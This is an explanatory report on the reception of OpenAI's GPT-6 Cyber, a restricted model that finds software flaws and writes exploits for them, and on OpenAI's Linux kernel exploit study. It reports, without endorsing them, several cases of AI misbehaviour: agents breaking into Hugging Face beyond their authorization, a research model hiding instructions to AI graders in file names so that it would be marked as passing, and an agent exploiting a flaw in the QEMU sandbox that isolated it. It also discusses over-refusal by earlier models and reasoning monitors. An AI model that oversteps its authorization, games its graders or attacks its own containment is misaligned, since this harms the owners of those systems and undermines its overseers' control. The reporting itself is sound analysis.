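# How the press and security experts reacted to OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber

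## What GPT-6 Cyber is and who may use it

GPT-6 Cyber is an artificial intelligence model that finds flaws in software, builds working attacks to prove they are real, and helps write the fixes. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released it on 5 November 2026 to a small group of approved customers. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) attributes the limited release to concern that the model could greatly strengthen cyberattacks in the wrong hands. OpenAI rates the model's hacking ability "Critical", the top level on its risk scale. The release set off an argument among journalists and security specialists about how dangerous such a model is and whom it helps. Much of that argument depends on a few technical terms, which are easiest to learn from an invented example.

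### One flaw, from discovery to fix

Suppose a university has a shared computer where several hundred students have ordinary accounts. Each student can open only their own files. The computer also runs a small open-source print program, whose code anyone may read and reuse. Because the program has to fetch files from every account, it runs with full control of the machine. Years ago, a programmer forgot to add a check on the length of a print job's title. That missing check is a **vulnerability**, a flaw that someone could use to break the software's security, though it may do no harm for a decade.

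One day a student sends a job with a very long title, and the program crashes, which only hints at a vulnerability. After a week of work, the student finds a series of steps that makes the program carry out the student's own commands with full control of the machine. Those steps are an **exploit**, because they turn the vulnerability into an actual breach. This flaw is a **local privilege escalation**, because it lifts someone with an ordinary account to full control. A stranger with no account would first have to get into one, for example by stealing a student's password. The flaw is also a **zero-day**, a vulnerability unknown to the people responsible for fixing it, who have so far had zero days to prepare.

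Those people are the program's **maintainers**, two volunteers who review and accept changes to its code. The student writes to them privately, and the three agree to keep the flaw secret until a fix is ready. This is **coordinated disclosure**, and the period of secrecy is an embargo. The student also sends a candidate patch, a proposed four-line fix. One maintainer discovers that it stops some older printers from working, rewrites it and tests it again. On the agreed day, the maintainers publish the finished **patch** with a **CVE** number, which identifies the flaw in a public catalogue so that everyone can refer to the same one.

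The university's computer remains open to attack until an administrator installs the new version, perhaps nine days later. Those nine days may be the most dangerous, because anyone can now compare the old code with the new and find the flaw.

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes how an earlier model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, found two unknown vulnerabilities in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. The model did much of the searching, but OpenAI's researchers still had to check the findings and report them privately to Google, which issued a fix under the number CVE-2026-15903.

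### A model that refuses less

GPT-6 Cyber is a version of GPT-6 Astra, the general-purpose model that OpenAI launched in September. Riley (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber, an Astra model*, reported that OpenAI trained it specifically for authorized vulnerability research, which means looking for flaws in systems with their owners' permission. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT‑6 Cyber*, puts equal weight on staying within the scope that researchers set. This emphasis follows an incident in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while working on a test assignment. Security people now use the term "scope violation" for cases where an AI agent attacks a system without its user's authorization.

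It is less clear how much the extra training improves GPT-6 Cyber's skill over Astra's. OpenAI reports that it leads on most security tasks, but the outside laboratory Irregular found the two models broadly comparable. A cyber model is also meant to refuse fewer requests.

Refusals have two causes. OpenAI runs filters around its ordinary models to screen security-related requests, and the models have also learned in training to turn some requests down by themselves. Both can stop honest defenders. In August OpenAI measured the effect with a set of advanced requests, such as getting around a login or linking several flaws into one attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model, completed 1.5% of them with the filters on and 2.0% with the filters off. GPT-5.5-Cyber, whose persistent refusals had drawn complaints from security researchers, completed 57.3%. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI built on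 Sol, completed 95.0%. For work of this kind, then, taking away the filters achieved almost nothing, and customers needed a differently trained model. (OpenAI chose the requests for their difficulty, so the figures do not describe how often Sol refuses everyday defensive work.)

OpenAI hesitates to give everyone the permissive version because a thief might send the same request as a company testing its own laptops. One of OpenAI's sample requests was for a tool that would get past the prompts protecting a Mac's stored passwords and then decrypt the browser's cookies. Sol refused, with and without filters, and GPT-5.5-Cyber also refused. GPT-5.6-Cyber started to explain a method.

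Finding a flaw in system code and writing an exploit for it take similar but not identical reasoning. The developer O'Shei (2026), in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, slightly overstates the similarity by calling the reasoning the very same. The student in the print-program case needed a week to get from the crash to the exploit. GPT-6 Cyber reproduced 1,724 Linux vulnerabilities but built working exploits for 948 of them, according to OpenAI figures in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026).

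Defensive and offensive work still overlap heavily, and both require exploits. A maintainer with a hundred bug reports needs to know which bugs are dangerous, and a working exploit shows this faster than arguing about it. An attacker could use the same code to attack. The difference is whether the person has permission, which nobody can tell from the code or, usually, from the wording of a request, so OpenAI vets its customers.

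### Who may use it

The vetting runs through Daybreak, OpenAI's cybersecurity program, which has two tiers of trusted access. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work. Daybreak Red is for offensive-style testing, in which a security team attacks a system with its owner's consent to see what gives way. OpenAI currently divides access like this:

| | Ordinary use | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
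| Who may apply | No application needed | Individuals, companies and governments | Businesses and other enterprises |
| Intended work | Reviewing code, modeling threats, patching | Sorting vulnerability reports, analyzing malware, responding to incidents, checking patches | Authorized attack tests, exploit development, controlled vulnerability research |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the organization also has Red | Fewer refusals |
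| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | No access | Access |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Access only with a separate approval |

Individuals who want Blue must pass an identity check and own a physical security key, a small device that proves who is signing in, according to OpenAI's instructions to applicants. They cannot apply for Red, although OpenAI says a few people have it as an exception. Access is narrower than in August, when the company described both tiers as open to approved individuals as well as organizations.

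Membership of Red does not automatically include access to GPT-6 Cyber either. OpenAI approves organizations for the model one by one after verifying their security arrangements, and signing a contract with OpenAI does not guarantee approval. An administrator must then switch Daybreak on for a particular project, because it is off by default. Customers can use the model through Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, or through the API, which lets their own software send requests to the model. API requests must come from approved networks, so a stolen password alone should not be enough to use the model from elsewhere. Some safeguards stay in place even for approved customers.

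Customers may use the model only on systems they own or have explicit permission to test. They may not resell access or build the model into a service for their own clients. OpenAI has a separate partner program for those uses. According to Axios, in *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model*, in August OpenAI was allowing companies including Accenture, IBM, CrowdStrike, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks to put its models into security products and managed services.

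O'Shei listed security teams at Mozilla, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks among the first to work with GPT-6 Cyber. Riley reported that on release day OpenAI promised to extend the model to every Daybreak Red customer over the following weeks, but OpenAI still requires the separate approval under its current rules. Riley also reported that defenders of critical infrastructure, such as power and water services, would get their own Daybreak Red group. Cost may matter to them as much as approval, and in September OpenAI said it would invest $1 billion to subsidize its security products for critical services, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI to unveil GPT-6 Cyber model*.

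### What "Critical" means

The rating comes from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy for models that could contribute to severe harm. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The framework sets two thresholds for cybersecurity.

A model is **High** if it removes existing bottlenecks to running cyber operations at scale. It could do this by automating either whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice. The worry at this level is more of the kinds of attack that already happen.

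A model is **Critical** if it can do either of two things:

- With suitable tools and no human help, it finds zero-days and develops working exploits for them, at every level of severity, in many well-defended critical systems in the real world.
- Given only a broad goal, it devises a new strategy for attacking well-defended targets and carries it out from start to finish.

The worry at the Critical level is an unprecedented kind of attack, such as one person breaking into military or industrial systems with a model's help. The framework dates from April 2025, but OpenAI repeated its definition of Critical almost word for word in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

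For a High model, OpenAI must put strong security controls around the model, add safeguards against misuse before outsiders get it, and add safeguards against the model's own misbehavior before using it on a large scale in-house. For a Critical model, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The safeguards must cover the model's development as well as its release, so they apply even if OpenAI never plans to release it. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the advice, and a board committee oversees the decision.

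A Critical rating therefore requires OpenAI to stop until it meets a condition, and OpenAI both sets that condition and judges whether it has met it. Astra was the first case. When OpenAI concluded in August that it could not rule out Critical ability in Astra, it paused whatever internal work on the model did not meet its stricter security requirements and let the rest continue. It moved tests into isolated environments, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and strengthened the protection of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief would need in order to copy it. It also set up monitors to check Astra's written reasoning and trigger a security response when they flagged a high-risk action. OpenAI put Astra on general release less than four weeks later.

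OpenAI requires two rounds of approval for GPT-6 Cyber because it combines similar ability to Astra's with fewer refusals. The rating alone cannot explain why so few customers have the model, since Astra has the same rating and ordinary customers can use it with the standard safeguards on.

### The cyber models of 2026

GPT-6 Cyber is OpenAI's fourth security model of the year. The main dates are these:

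- **April:** OpenAI launches GPT-5.4-Cyber, the first of the series. TechRadar's *'Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense'* reported lower refusal boundaries and a plan to reach thousands of verified users.
- **22 June:** The full version of GPT-5.5-Cyber arrives with OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026), after a limited preview.
- **7 August:** OpenAI announces that it cannot rule out Critical ability in Astra, and delays the model's release.
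- **10 August:** OpenAI launches GPT-5.6-Cyber, which it rates High, and introduces the Blue and Red tiers.
- **1 September:** OpenAI sets out its plan for releasing Astra, with a group of testers getting the most advanced security abilities first.
- **3 September:** OpenAI releases Astra and confirms, in its *Safety overview* (2026), that this is its first model to reach Critical.
- **24 September:** Forlini reports that a limited number of Daybreak Red customers are already testing GPT-6 Cyber.
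- **4 November:** OpenAI presents its Linux study, an automated search that found and patched hundreds of vulnerabilities in the kernel, the core of the operating system.
- **5 November:** OpenAI releases GPT-6 Cyber.

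## How news outlets reported the release

The business magazine Fortune reported the release at noon New York time on 5 November, and news sites in the United States, India, China and Ukraine followed over the next two days. Almost all of their facts came from OpenAI, because only a handful of approved security customers could use the model and most of the articles appeared within a day and a half. The outlets differed mainly in which of OpenAI's facts they put first, such as the model's use in repairing browsers or its danger rating, the highest OpenAI gives.

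The title of OpenAI's announcement presents GPT-6 Cyber as progress in "aligned cybersecurity agents", meaning agents that do what their users intend and no more. The announcement opens by claiming that the model is better than earlier models at finding and fixing vulnerabilities and stays more reliably within the limits that researchers set. The Critical rating appears in neither the title nor the subtitle, so the outlets that led with it made that choice themselves.

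### What the alarm was about

The headline of Shao's report for Fortune placed the launch "amid growing alarm about AI-driven cyber attacks". A summary line, of the kind search engines show under a headline, added that in the wrong hands the model "could supercharge cyberattacks". The article itself is calmer. It opens by describing a model for "helping cybersecurity professionals", then explains that so few customers have it because of the risk of misuse. The text doesn't use the word "supercharge" or mention the Critical rating.

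The headline and the summary line refer to separate dangers. People are already using other AI models to attack companies, which is a reason to want GPT-6 Cyber for defense. A thief or a dishonest customer might also misuse it, so there is reason to keep it from most people. OpenAI accepts both points. Someone who only skims the headline could easily conclude that the new model was behind the attacks, but none of the reports contains evidence of that.

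In Ukraine, InternetUA's *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Cyber* (2026) used stronger language about the attacks and was friendlier to the model. Its first sentence attributes the onset of a cybersecurity crisis to AI-assisted attacks and introduces GPT-6 Cyber as a tool for finding flaws, checking whether an attacker could exploit them and developing fixes. A line under the headline describes the model as a way to test the resilience of critical infrastructure. Describing the attacks as a crisis makes the tool more welcome, but the opening gives no figures for them.

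Shao's article is largely a business story. Its photograph shows Dali Rajic, OpenAI's new chief revenue officer, who used to work in security software, and the caption describes the model as part of a push to sell security tools to businesses. Shao cites a September forecast by the research firm Gartner that worldwide spending on AI cybersecurity would reach $51.3 billion in 2026, nearly double the 2025 figure of $25.9 billion. According to Shao, OpenAI sees this market as an important way to win more corporate customers, and Google and Anthropic are competing for the same buyers. Fortune had also treated OpenAI's plans as a business story in September, when Forlini compared the planned cyber model and matching product to the company's earlier pairing of GPT and ChatGPT.

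Gartner's forecast is evidence that businesses will pay for protection. It does not show that attacks have doubled, and Shao gives no figure for OpenAI's share of the money. Shao's attention to sales is still useful, because a company that sells defenses gains when its customers feel threatened, and OpenAI may profit from the alarm even if it is right about the attacks. Most of the other reporters wrote little about this. Riley, writing for the technology site SiliconANGLE, also mentioned the competitors, but as further examples of companies that give vetted defenders early or special access to a model.

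### "Critical" in the headline

Yicai's *OpenAI推出GPT-6 Cyber，其网络安全评级为“关键”级* (2026), a two-sentence brief from a Chinese business news outlet, has the model's "Critical" cybersecurity rating in its headline. Channel NewsAsia in Singapore also led with the rating. Yicai's first sentence covers the model's release to a small group of vetted customers, its purpose of finding and exploiting flaws, and the rating. The second gives OpenAI's explanation that the model should help researchers fix flaws before attackers succeed.

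Yicai's translation may have understated the danger. It renders "Critical" as 关键 (*guānjiàn*), which usually means "key" or "crucial", so a Chinese reader could take the headline to mean that the model is vital to cybersecurity. The English word can mislead in the same way, though less so. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Cyber Developed 948 Linux Exploits* (2026) begins by reporting that OpenAI classified the model as "Critical for cybersecurity", which readers unfamiliar with the Preparedness Framework might take as praise.

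Security people also use "critical" for individual flaws. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber After AI Helps Find 81 Firefox Flaws* (2026), an article on a cybersecurity news site, uses the word in both senses within a few paragraphs, first for OpenAI's rating of the model and then for the severity of a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression library. The Brotli flaw scored 9.2 out of 10 on the standard scale for vulnerabilities, which is unrelated to OpenAI's framework.

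Leading with the Critical rating also made it look newer than it was. Riley mentions that Astra already had it, but Yicai and EconoTimes do not. EconoTimes calls the rating "a designation accompanying restricted access", so readers would reasonably assume that the public cannot use a Critical model. However, Astra is on general release.

### Restraint, repairs and exploits

Riley's SiliconANGLE article focused on the other half of OpenAI's message, about keeping the model within the limits of an authorized job even when the customer is honest. The headline describes a model "built to keep vulnerability research in scope", and the second paragraph recalls the July break-in at Hugging Face to explain why such a model is needed. Riley's account is less flattering to OpenAI than the headline suggests, because it presents the training as a response to the company's own failure.

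The most reassuring account came from India. Free Press Journal republished *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber, New AI Model Designed To Detect Software Vulnerabilities* (2026) from the news agency ANI, under a headline that ends with "Help Fix Flaws". The first sentence says that the model can identify weaknesses, "develop ways to test them" and help security teams with repairs. A way to test a weakness is usually an exploit here, but ANI doesn't use that word until the second paragraph, where it presents the 948 Linux exploits as a sign of skill at detecting and assessing risks. Yicai's much shorter report states plainly that the model exploits flaws.

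The Hacker News opened with OpenAI's description of the model as a major step forward and gave its Critical rating in the second paragraph. The headline listed both 81 Firefox flaws found and 948 Linux exploits built.

The trade site eSecurity Planet struck a similar balance. *OpenAI Unveils GPT-6 Cyber* (Abdullahi, 2026) had the headline "Stronger Exploits, Tighter Safeguards", and its summary also mentions restricted access for authorized researchers. The headline repeats OpenAI's two opening claims but replaces finding and fixing vulnerabilities with the blunter word "exploits". The site described the previous model more gently in August, when *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.6-Cyber for Advanced Defensive Security Testing* (Jungco, 2026) counted developing exploit chains as "advanced defensive work". The articles have different authors, so the contrast may reflect the two writers more than any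 change of view at the site.

Elias Mercer wrote two EconoTimes articles that emphasized different parts of the same OpenAI claims. The first, published on 6 November, opens with the Critical rating under a headline about Linux exploits. *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026), published about 34 hours later, opens with the Firefox flaws and OpenAI's suggested fixes, presented as an example of AI contributing to browser security. It mentions the Linux exploits in the line below the headline and the rating in the second paragraph.

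Headlines about OpenAI's Linux study differed in much the same way. Fadilpašić (2026) emphasized the repairs in *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel*, while Kovacs (2026) emphasized the break-ins in *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws*.

The main reports of the release compare like this:

| Report | Distinctive words of the headline | First fact | What leads | Who is quoted or paraphrased | Main figures from OpenAI |
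|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shao, Fortune, 5 Nov | "amid growing alarm" | A new model to help security professionals | Danger in the headline, defensive use in the text | OpenAI and Gartner, paraphrased | 81 Firefox flaws; 948 Linux exploits, 588 of them for unknown flaws |
| Riley, SiliconANGLE, 5 Nov | "in scope" | A version of Astra for authorized research | Restraint | OpenAI and Irregular, paraphrased | 81 Firefox flaws; scope violations in 0.07% of test runs |
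| Yicai, 6 Nov | Rated "Critical" (in Chinese) | Release to a few vetted customers | Danger | OpenAI, paraphrased | None |
| EconoTimes, 6 Nov | "Developed 948 Linux Exploits" | The Critical rating | Danger | A Firefox engineer, quoted; OpenAI, paraphrased | 1,724 Linux flaws reproduced; 948 exploits; 81 Firefox flaws |
| The Hacker News, 6 Nov | "81 Firefox Flaws, 948 Linux Exploits" | A major step forward, in OpenAI's description | Research progress | OpenAI, quoted | The two in the headline; 99.93% of test runs within bounds |
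| Free Press Journal, 6 Nov | "Help Fix Flaws" | A model that finds, tests and helps fix flaws | Defensive value | OpenAI, quoted | 81 Firefox flaws; 948 Linux exploits; several test scores |
| InternetUA, 7 Nov | Found flaws in Firefox and Linux (in Ukrainian) | A crisis caused by AI-assisted attacks | Danger from attackers, with the model as a remedy | OpenAI, paraphrased | 81 Firefox flaws; 948 Linux exploits; several test scores |

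Seven articles are a small sample, and five of them are in English. The column on what each article leads with involves judgment, and another reader might classify The Hacker News differently. Editors often write the headlines, so when an alarming headline runs over a calm article, as at Fortune, different people may have written them. ANI sells its articles to many outlets, so if ten newspapers carried the same one, they would still reflect only one reporter's reading of the announcement.

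### What came from outside OpenAI

Riley and Mercer did the most to check OpenAI's account against other information. Riley reported both OpenAI's claim to have outperformed Astra and a more modest finding from Irregular, an outside laboratory, that GPT-6 Cyber stood out only on long tasks with many steps. Shao gave only OpenAI's version. Riley also reported that neither model got past the fully hardened targets in one set of OpenAI's tests, a limit that Shao and Mercer left out. But Riley said Irregular was named in OpenAI's system card, the technical document that accompanies a model, so Irregular's finding also seems to have reached the press through OpenAI.

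Mercer compared OpenAI's count of 81 Firefox flaws with the 27 October security advisory for Firefox 159 from Mozilla, the browser's maker. In the advisory, Mozilla credits people at OpenAI with some entries but does not give a total of 81. This is consistent with OpenAI's count, since Mozilla may have spread the fixes over several versions and an advisory need not add up flaws by finder. Mozilla's record independently confirmed that some of the flaws were real, but readers had to rely on OpenAI for the total.

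Mercer also quoted Brian Grinstead, a senior Firefox engineer, who described the browser at the start of 2026 as "one of the world's most hardened and scrutinized codebases". If so, finding 81 serious flaws in it was impressive, but the quoted remark does not assess the model. Irregular's result, in Riley's article, is the only outside assessment of GPT-6 Cyber in these three reports, and none of them quotes an independent security specialist on the model.

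The Hacker News reported more details than most outlets, although these also came from OpenAI. It reported that OpenAI planned, from 29 November, to use the content of Daybreak Blue sessions on personal accounts to improve its models, even if users had turned off the setting that normally allows this. Researchers may discuss unpublished flaws in those sessions, so some probably cared more about this change than about any test score.

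The same article describes newly disclosed cases of misbehavior by OpenAI's models. In July a research model tried to cheat on a test by hiding instructions to the graders inside file names, and two of the three AI graders gave it full marks. The cases involved Astra and an internal research model, so they are not evidence that GPT-6 Cyber does the same. But GPT-6 Cyber is built on Astra, so they are relevant to a promise that it will behave well.

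In August The Hacker News had been more skeptical about GPT-5.6-Cyber. It reported OpenAI's admission that the model did worse than the general-purpose Sol on an open-ended test of finding a flaw, proving it and writing a good report, because its reports were sometimes too short. It also included results from 1Password, a company that makes a password manager, on how well AI models fix flaws:

- 26.0% of the fixes fully removed the flaw without materially changing how the software behaved.
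- 20.1% removed the flaw but changed the software's behavior.
- 53.9% failed to remove the flaw, introduced a new one, or both.

GPT-6 Cyber may well write better fixes than the models in that research, which included ChatGPT 5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. A comparable figure would have helped readers in November, when OpenAI again promoted a model for fixing flaws as well as finding them.

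Elsewhere, several publishers could repeat a claim without adding a second source. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Cyber Model Found Ways to Attack Nearly 1,000 Linux Flaws* (2026) consists mainly of a passage from Axios, which was relaying OpenAI's figures. One reader of the technology news site commented, "Source: #TrustMeBro." The complaint is fair about the reporting but too harsh if applied to the Firefox flaws, because Mozilla had already published fixes and credited people at OpenAI.

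### The same numbers in different words

Most reports drew on the same few figures, and the wording changed how impressive or worrying they sounded. In one test, OpenAI surrounded the model with easy targets that it had no permission to attack. The Hacker News reported that GPT-6 Cyber left them alone in 99.93% of cases, up from 94.49% for its predecessor. Riley reported the same results as violations, which fell from 5.51% of runs to 0.07%. Riley's wording makes the change sound like the near-elimination of a serious fault rather than a slight improvement on a good score.

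Riley's version is more useful to a company deciding whether to run the model on its network. In a thousand such test runs, the company would expect about 55 violations from the old model and fewer than one from the new. The test was designed to tempt the model and omitted the safety instructions that OpenAI adds in normal use, so these rates do not predict how often the model would misbehave in ordinary work.

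The outlets also differed on who had found the flaws. Shao wrote that researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find them. Mercer's first article credited OpenAI's researchers with the Linux exploits, but its headline credited the model. The Free Press Journal article attributed nearly all the work to the model. These differences affect how dangerous the model sounds, because the Critical rating depends partly on how much a model can do without people. According to the Axios passage on Slashdot, which describes the division of labor more precisely, an automated system identified the Linux flaws and found ways to exploit them, and human researchers reviewed the findings before reporting them.

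Free Press Journal and InternetUA both reported that GPT-6 Cyber completed 95% of the tasks in a test called RemoteExploitBench, while Astra, with Daybreak Blue access, refused them all. Free Press Journal added that GPT-6 Cyber failed only one task, which implies that the test had only about 20. Astra's score of zero doesn't measure its skill, because it refused every task.

Free Press Journal and InternetUA describe one of the scores differently. OpenAI had the models look for flaws in web applications, and GPT-6 Cyber scored 40.3% against Astra's 32%. Free Press Journal calls this a recall score, which normally means the share of existing flaws that a model found. InternetUA describes it as the rate at which the model exploited flaws, which is harder than finding them.

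## The Linux and Firefox bug hunts and the headlines they produced

Most of the striking figures in the coverage come from two searches OpenAI ran before the release, in the Linux kernel and the Firefox browser. The kernel shares out memory, files and hardware among all the programs on a Linux machine, so anyone who controls it controls the rest, a level of control Linux users call "root". OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, published the day before GPT-6 Cyber came out, describes an automated system that looked for ways an ordinary user could gain root, proved them with exploits and drafted the fixes. In one run it did this for 948 flaws, at a cost of about $1.2 million.

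When the study ended, the Linux kernel's main code contained fixes for 61 of nearly 1,000 flaws. Two technology sites wrongly reported that OpenAI had patched or fixed them all.

### How the Linux search worked

The run and its analysis took ten days in October and used the kernel code that was current at the time. Leong (2026), in *OpenAI Just Found Nearly 1,000 Ways To Gain Root Access In Linux*, describes a production line of AI agents: scouts chose code worth reading, analysts looked for suspicious logic in it, and other agents tested and exploited whatever the analysts flagged. Antipov (2026), in *$1279 за каждый root. OpenAI натравила ИИ на ядро Linux*, gives the fullest figures for the stages:

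| Stage | What the agents did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing code | Picked the parts of the kernel most worth reading | 5,034 areas, 2.8 million lines |
| Proposing flaws | Read those parts and flagged likely mistakes | 2,308 candidates in 12 hours |
| Reproducing | Wrote small test programs and ran them in isolated machines | 1,724 flaws in 30 hours |
| Judging exploitability | Tried to turn each reproduced flaw into an attack | 1,169 root exploits, covering 948 flaws, and 291 information leaks |
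| Drafting patches | Wrote proposed fixes for people to review | Candidate patches for the 948 flaws |

The scouts selected about 7% of the kernel, in pieces averaging some 560 lines. They chose the most promising code, so nobody can estimate the total number of flaws by dividing 948 by 7%, which would give more than 13,500. The other 93% probably has fewer exploitable flaws per line, and much of it runs only on particular hardware.

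The first reader to comment on *948 уязвимостей в ядре Linux с подтверждёнными эксплоитами для получения прав root* (2026), a report on the Russian open-source news site OpenNET, asked how many of the exploits the AI had hallucinated. That would be a good question about the 2,308 candidates, since language models can write convincing reports of flaws that don't exist. To catch such mistakes in later stages, the agents ran their test programs on virtual machines, software imitations of a computer, alongside tools that detect memory errors. A made-up flaw would normally produce no error. This testing eliminated 584 candidates, about a quarter, though some of those may be real because the system lacked the time or the right conditions to confirm every one.

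An exploit faces a harder test because it has to end with root access, but even root access doesn't show that it used the intended flaw. In an early run, 20 of 200 successful attacks reached root through a different flaw from the one assigned, according to Antipov. In the print-program example, the student might write an exploit for the missing length check and take over the university's machine, but get in through a mistake in the backup software. The machine would be just as open to attack, but the exploit wouldn't show that the print program's flaw could be exploited, and patching the print program wouldn't stop it. OpenAI tightened its procedure after finding the error.

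The agents found working exploits for 55% of the reproduced flaws (948 of 1,724). This may slightly understate their success rate, because OpenAI merged variants among the 1,169 root exploits to get 948 flaws, while the 1,724 may still contain similar duplicates. Without the merging, the rate is 68%. Both percentages are high for a process in which no person chose which flaws to pursue.

One agent also found a flaw in QEMU, the program that imitated a computer and kept the tests isolated. OpenNET reports that the agent traced repeated crashes in its kernel exploit attempts to QEMU and added the flaw to its findings, and that an agent at the next stage wrote an exploit for it. The system was finding flaws in the software that isolated it, though that isn't the same as an agent escaping from its test machine. OpenAI had reason to take the finding seriously after its agents broke into Hugging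 Face in July.

### Which model did the work

News reports disagree about which model ran the search. OpenNET names GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Cyber, while Slashdot and Bot Mutiny name GPT-6 Cyber. In its introduction to the study, OpenAI calls it only "our cyber model". Kovacs describes an unreleased model, as does Radar Digital's *OpenAI generates 948 root exploits on Linux for US$ 1.2 million*.

That description rules out the older models, which customers were already using by October. GPT-6 Cyber came out one day after the study, and according to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI credited it with the 1,724 reproduced flaws and the 948 exploits in its launch announcement. So the study's model was GPT-6 Cyber, perhaps in a slightly earlier version than customers received. OpenNET may have taken the older names from a comparison, because one section of the study is about stronger models finding more vulnerabilities.

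OpenAI had done a similar run in July with GPT-5.6 Sol, its general-purpose model. It used the same harness, meaning the software that gives a model its tools and passes work from one stage to the next. The two runs compare like this:

| | July, GPT-5.6 Sol | October, GPT-6 Cyber |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws with working root exploits | 166 | 948 |
| API cost | $513,690 | $1,213,430 |
| Cost per flaw | about $3,095 | about $1,280 |

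The later run exploited 5.7 times as many flaws, but it also cost 2.4 times as much. The cost per flaw, which fell by 59%, is a more modest and probably fairer measure of the improvement. Radar Digital points out that the kernel had also received three more months of fixes and security improvements by October, so the new model may have had a harder job. (Developers add new code in three months as well, and new code brings new flaws.)

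The comparison with Sol is hard to interpret because Sol is trained to refuse most advanced security requests. OpenAI evidently got it to write exploits for the July run, but if it refused some of the work, the 5.7-fold gain partly reflects fewer refusals. A comparison with GPT-5.6-Cyber, which seldom refuses, would have better measured the new model's gain in skill.

Several outlets reported that the model had used at least ten previously unknown attack techniques. Radar Digital adds that OpenAI found them by examining a sample of 166 exploits, that outside experts had not seen them before either, and that OpenAI is keeping the details private. July's run also produced exploits for 166 flaws, which may be a coincidence. But if the sample was the July set, at least some of the credit for the new techniques belongs to Sol, a model that came out months earlier and that OpenAI did not rate Critical.

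### How far the exploits reach

OpenAI tested the exploits on an ordinary Linux distribution with its usual protections turned on. OpenNET lists four of these protections, including one that puts the kernel in an unpredictable place in memory each time the machine starts. Many of the exploits might therefore work on a real server with a similar setup.

The bugs are local privilege escalations, so an attacker would still need an ordinary account on the server. Antipov stresses that the study does not mean an outsider can break into any Linux machine over the internet.

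OpenAI also tried a much harder target, the Linux system that researchers attack in Google's kernelCTF competition. That system has stronger defenses and exposes fewer features to attackers. OpenNET reports that 21 of the root exploits and 25 information leaks worked on it, and that kernelCTF competitors had demonstrated 26 root exploits in all of 2026.

OpenAI's system nearly matched a year's public results in a single run. Its total of 21 is large, but the comparison slightly overstates the achievement, because the competition counts only what researchers choose to submit, and they can also sell a good kernel exploit elsewhere.

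It is also only about one in 45 of the 948. This is not a precise failure rate, because the agents may not have adapted every exploit to the harder system, but the drop is so large that the extra defenses must have stopped many attacks. Without waiting for a maintainer to fix anything, Linux administrators can switch off unused kernel features and restrict what each program may do. OpenAI recommends stronger isolation between processes as well as faster patching, according to Antipov.

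### What $1,280 leaves out

OpenAI spent $1,213,430 in API credits, or $1,279.99 for each of the 948 flaws, which most reports rounded down to $1,279. The figure covers every stage, including dead ends and the drafting of patches.

OpenAI got the average by searching 2.8 million lines and dividing the total cost by everything it found, so the figure also isn't the price of a single exploit. An attacker who needed only one exploit could stop after the first success and skip the patches. That might cost far less than $1.2 million in total, though nobody has reported what the first exploit cost. For now, such an attacker would also need access to GPT-6 Cyber or something comparable.

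OpenAI compared the exploits to those that win prizes at Pwn2Own and TyphoonPWN, two contests that pay researchers for such work. OpenNET puts the prizes at $20,000 to $70,000 per exploit. At those rates the 948 exploits would be worth between $18.9 million and $66.3 million, although Antipov notes that this figure does not reflect any actual sale or award. The comparison is weak evidence that the run was a great bargain, because organizers set prizes for rare exploits and would cut them or close the contest if one company submitted 948. A prize also has to reward a researcher for months of work that might have come to nothing, whereas the API bill leaves out the salaries of the OpenAI staff who built the system.

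The API bill doesn't include the cost of the work by OpenAI's researchers, who had to check findings before reporting them, or by the outside experts who looked at the exploitation techniques. It also reflects what OpenAI would charge a customer, which may be more or less than it costs the company to run the model.

The largest omission may be the work of the kernel's maintainers, who do not work for OpenAI. If a maintainer needed two hours to understand each report, judge the candidate patch and test it, 948 flaws would take 1,896 hours, close to a full working year for one person, whereas the agents produced the exploits in days. The two-hour figure is invented, and a difficult fix could take days. The same maintainers were already "completely overwhelmed" by the number of reports, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release*.

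### What "previously known" means

Fortune reported that OpenAI counted 588 of the 948 flaws as previously unknown. Somebody already knew about the other 360, but the study's other figures suggest that these were not simply old, catalogued bugs that the model found again.

Antipov and Radar Digital both report that, at the end of the ten days, developers had fixed 61 of the flaws in the kernel's main code, were preparing patches for 43 and were publicly discussing 299. The 61 and the 299 add up to 360, so OpenAI appears to have called a flaw "known" if developers had fixed it or were publicly discussing it by the end of the study. The 43 would then be among the 299, which makes sense because kernel developers usually post a patch for public comment before accepting it.

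If this reading is right, many of the 360 were known only in a weak sense. The agents had searched current code, which still contained the flaws, and some of the flaws may have come to light during the study. Radar Digital notes that the totals partly reflect independent work by Linux developers. Fadilpašić mentions in the line below the headline that a third of the flaws were already being discussed publicly, which matches the 299, or 32%.

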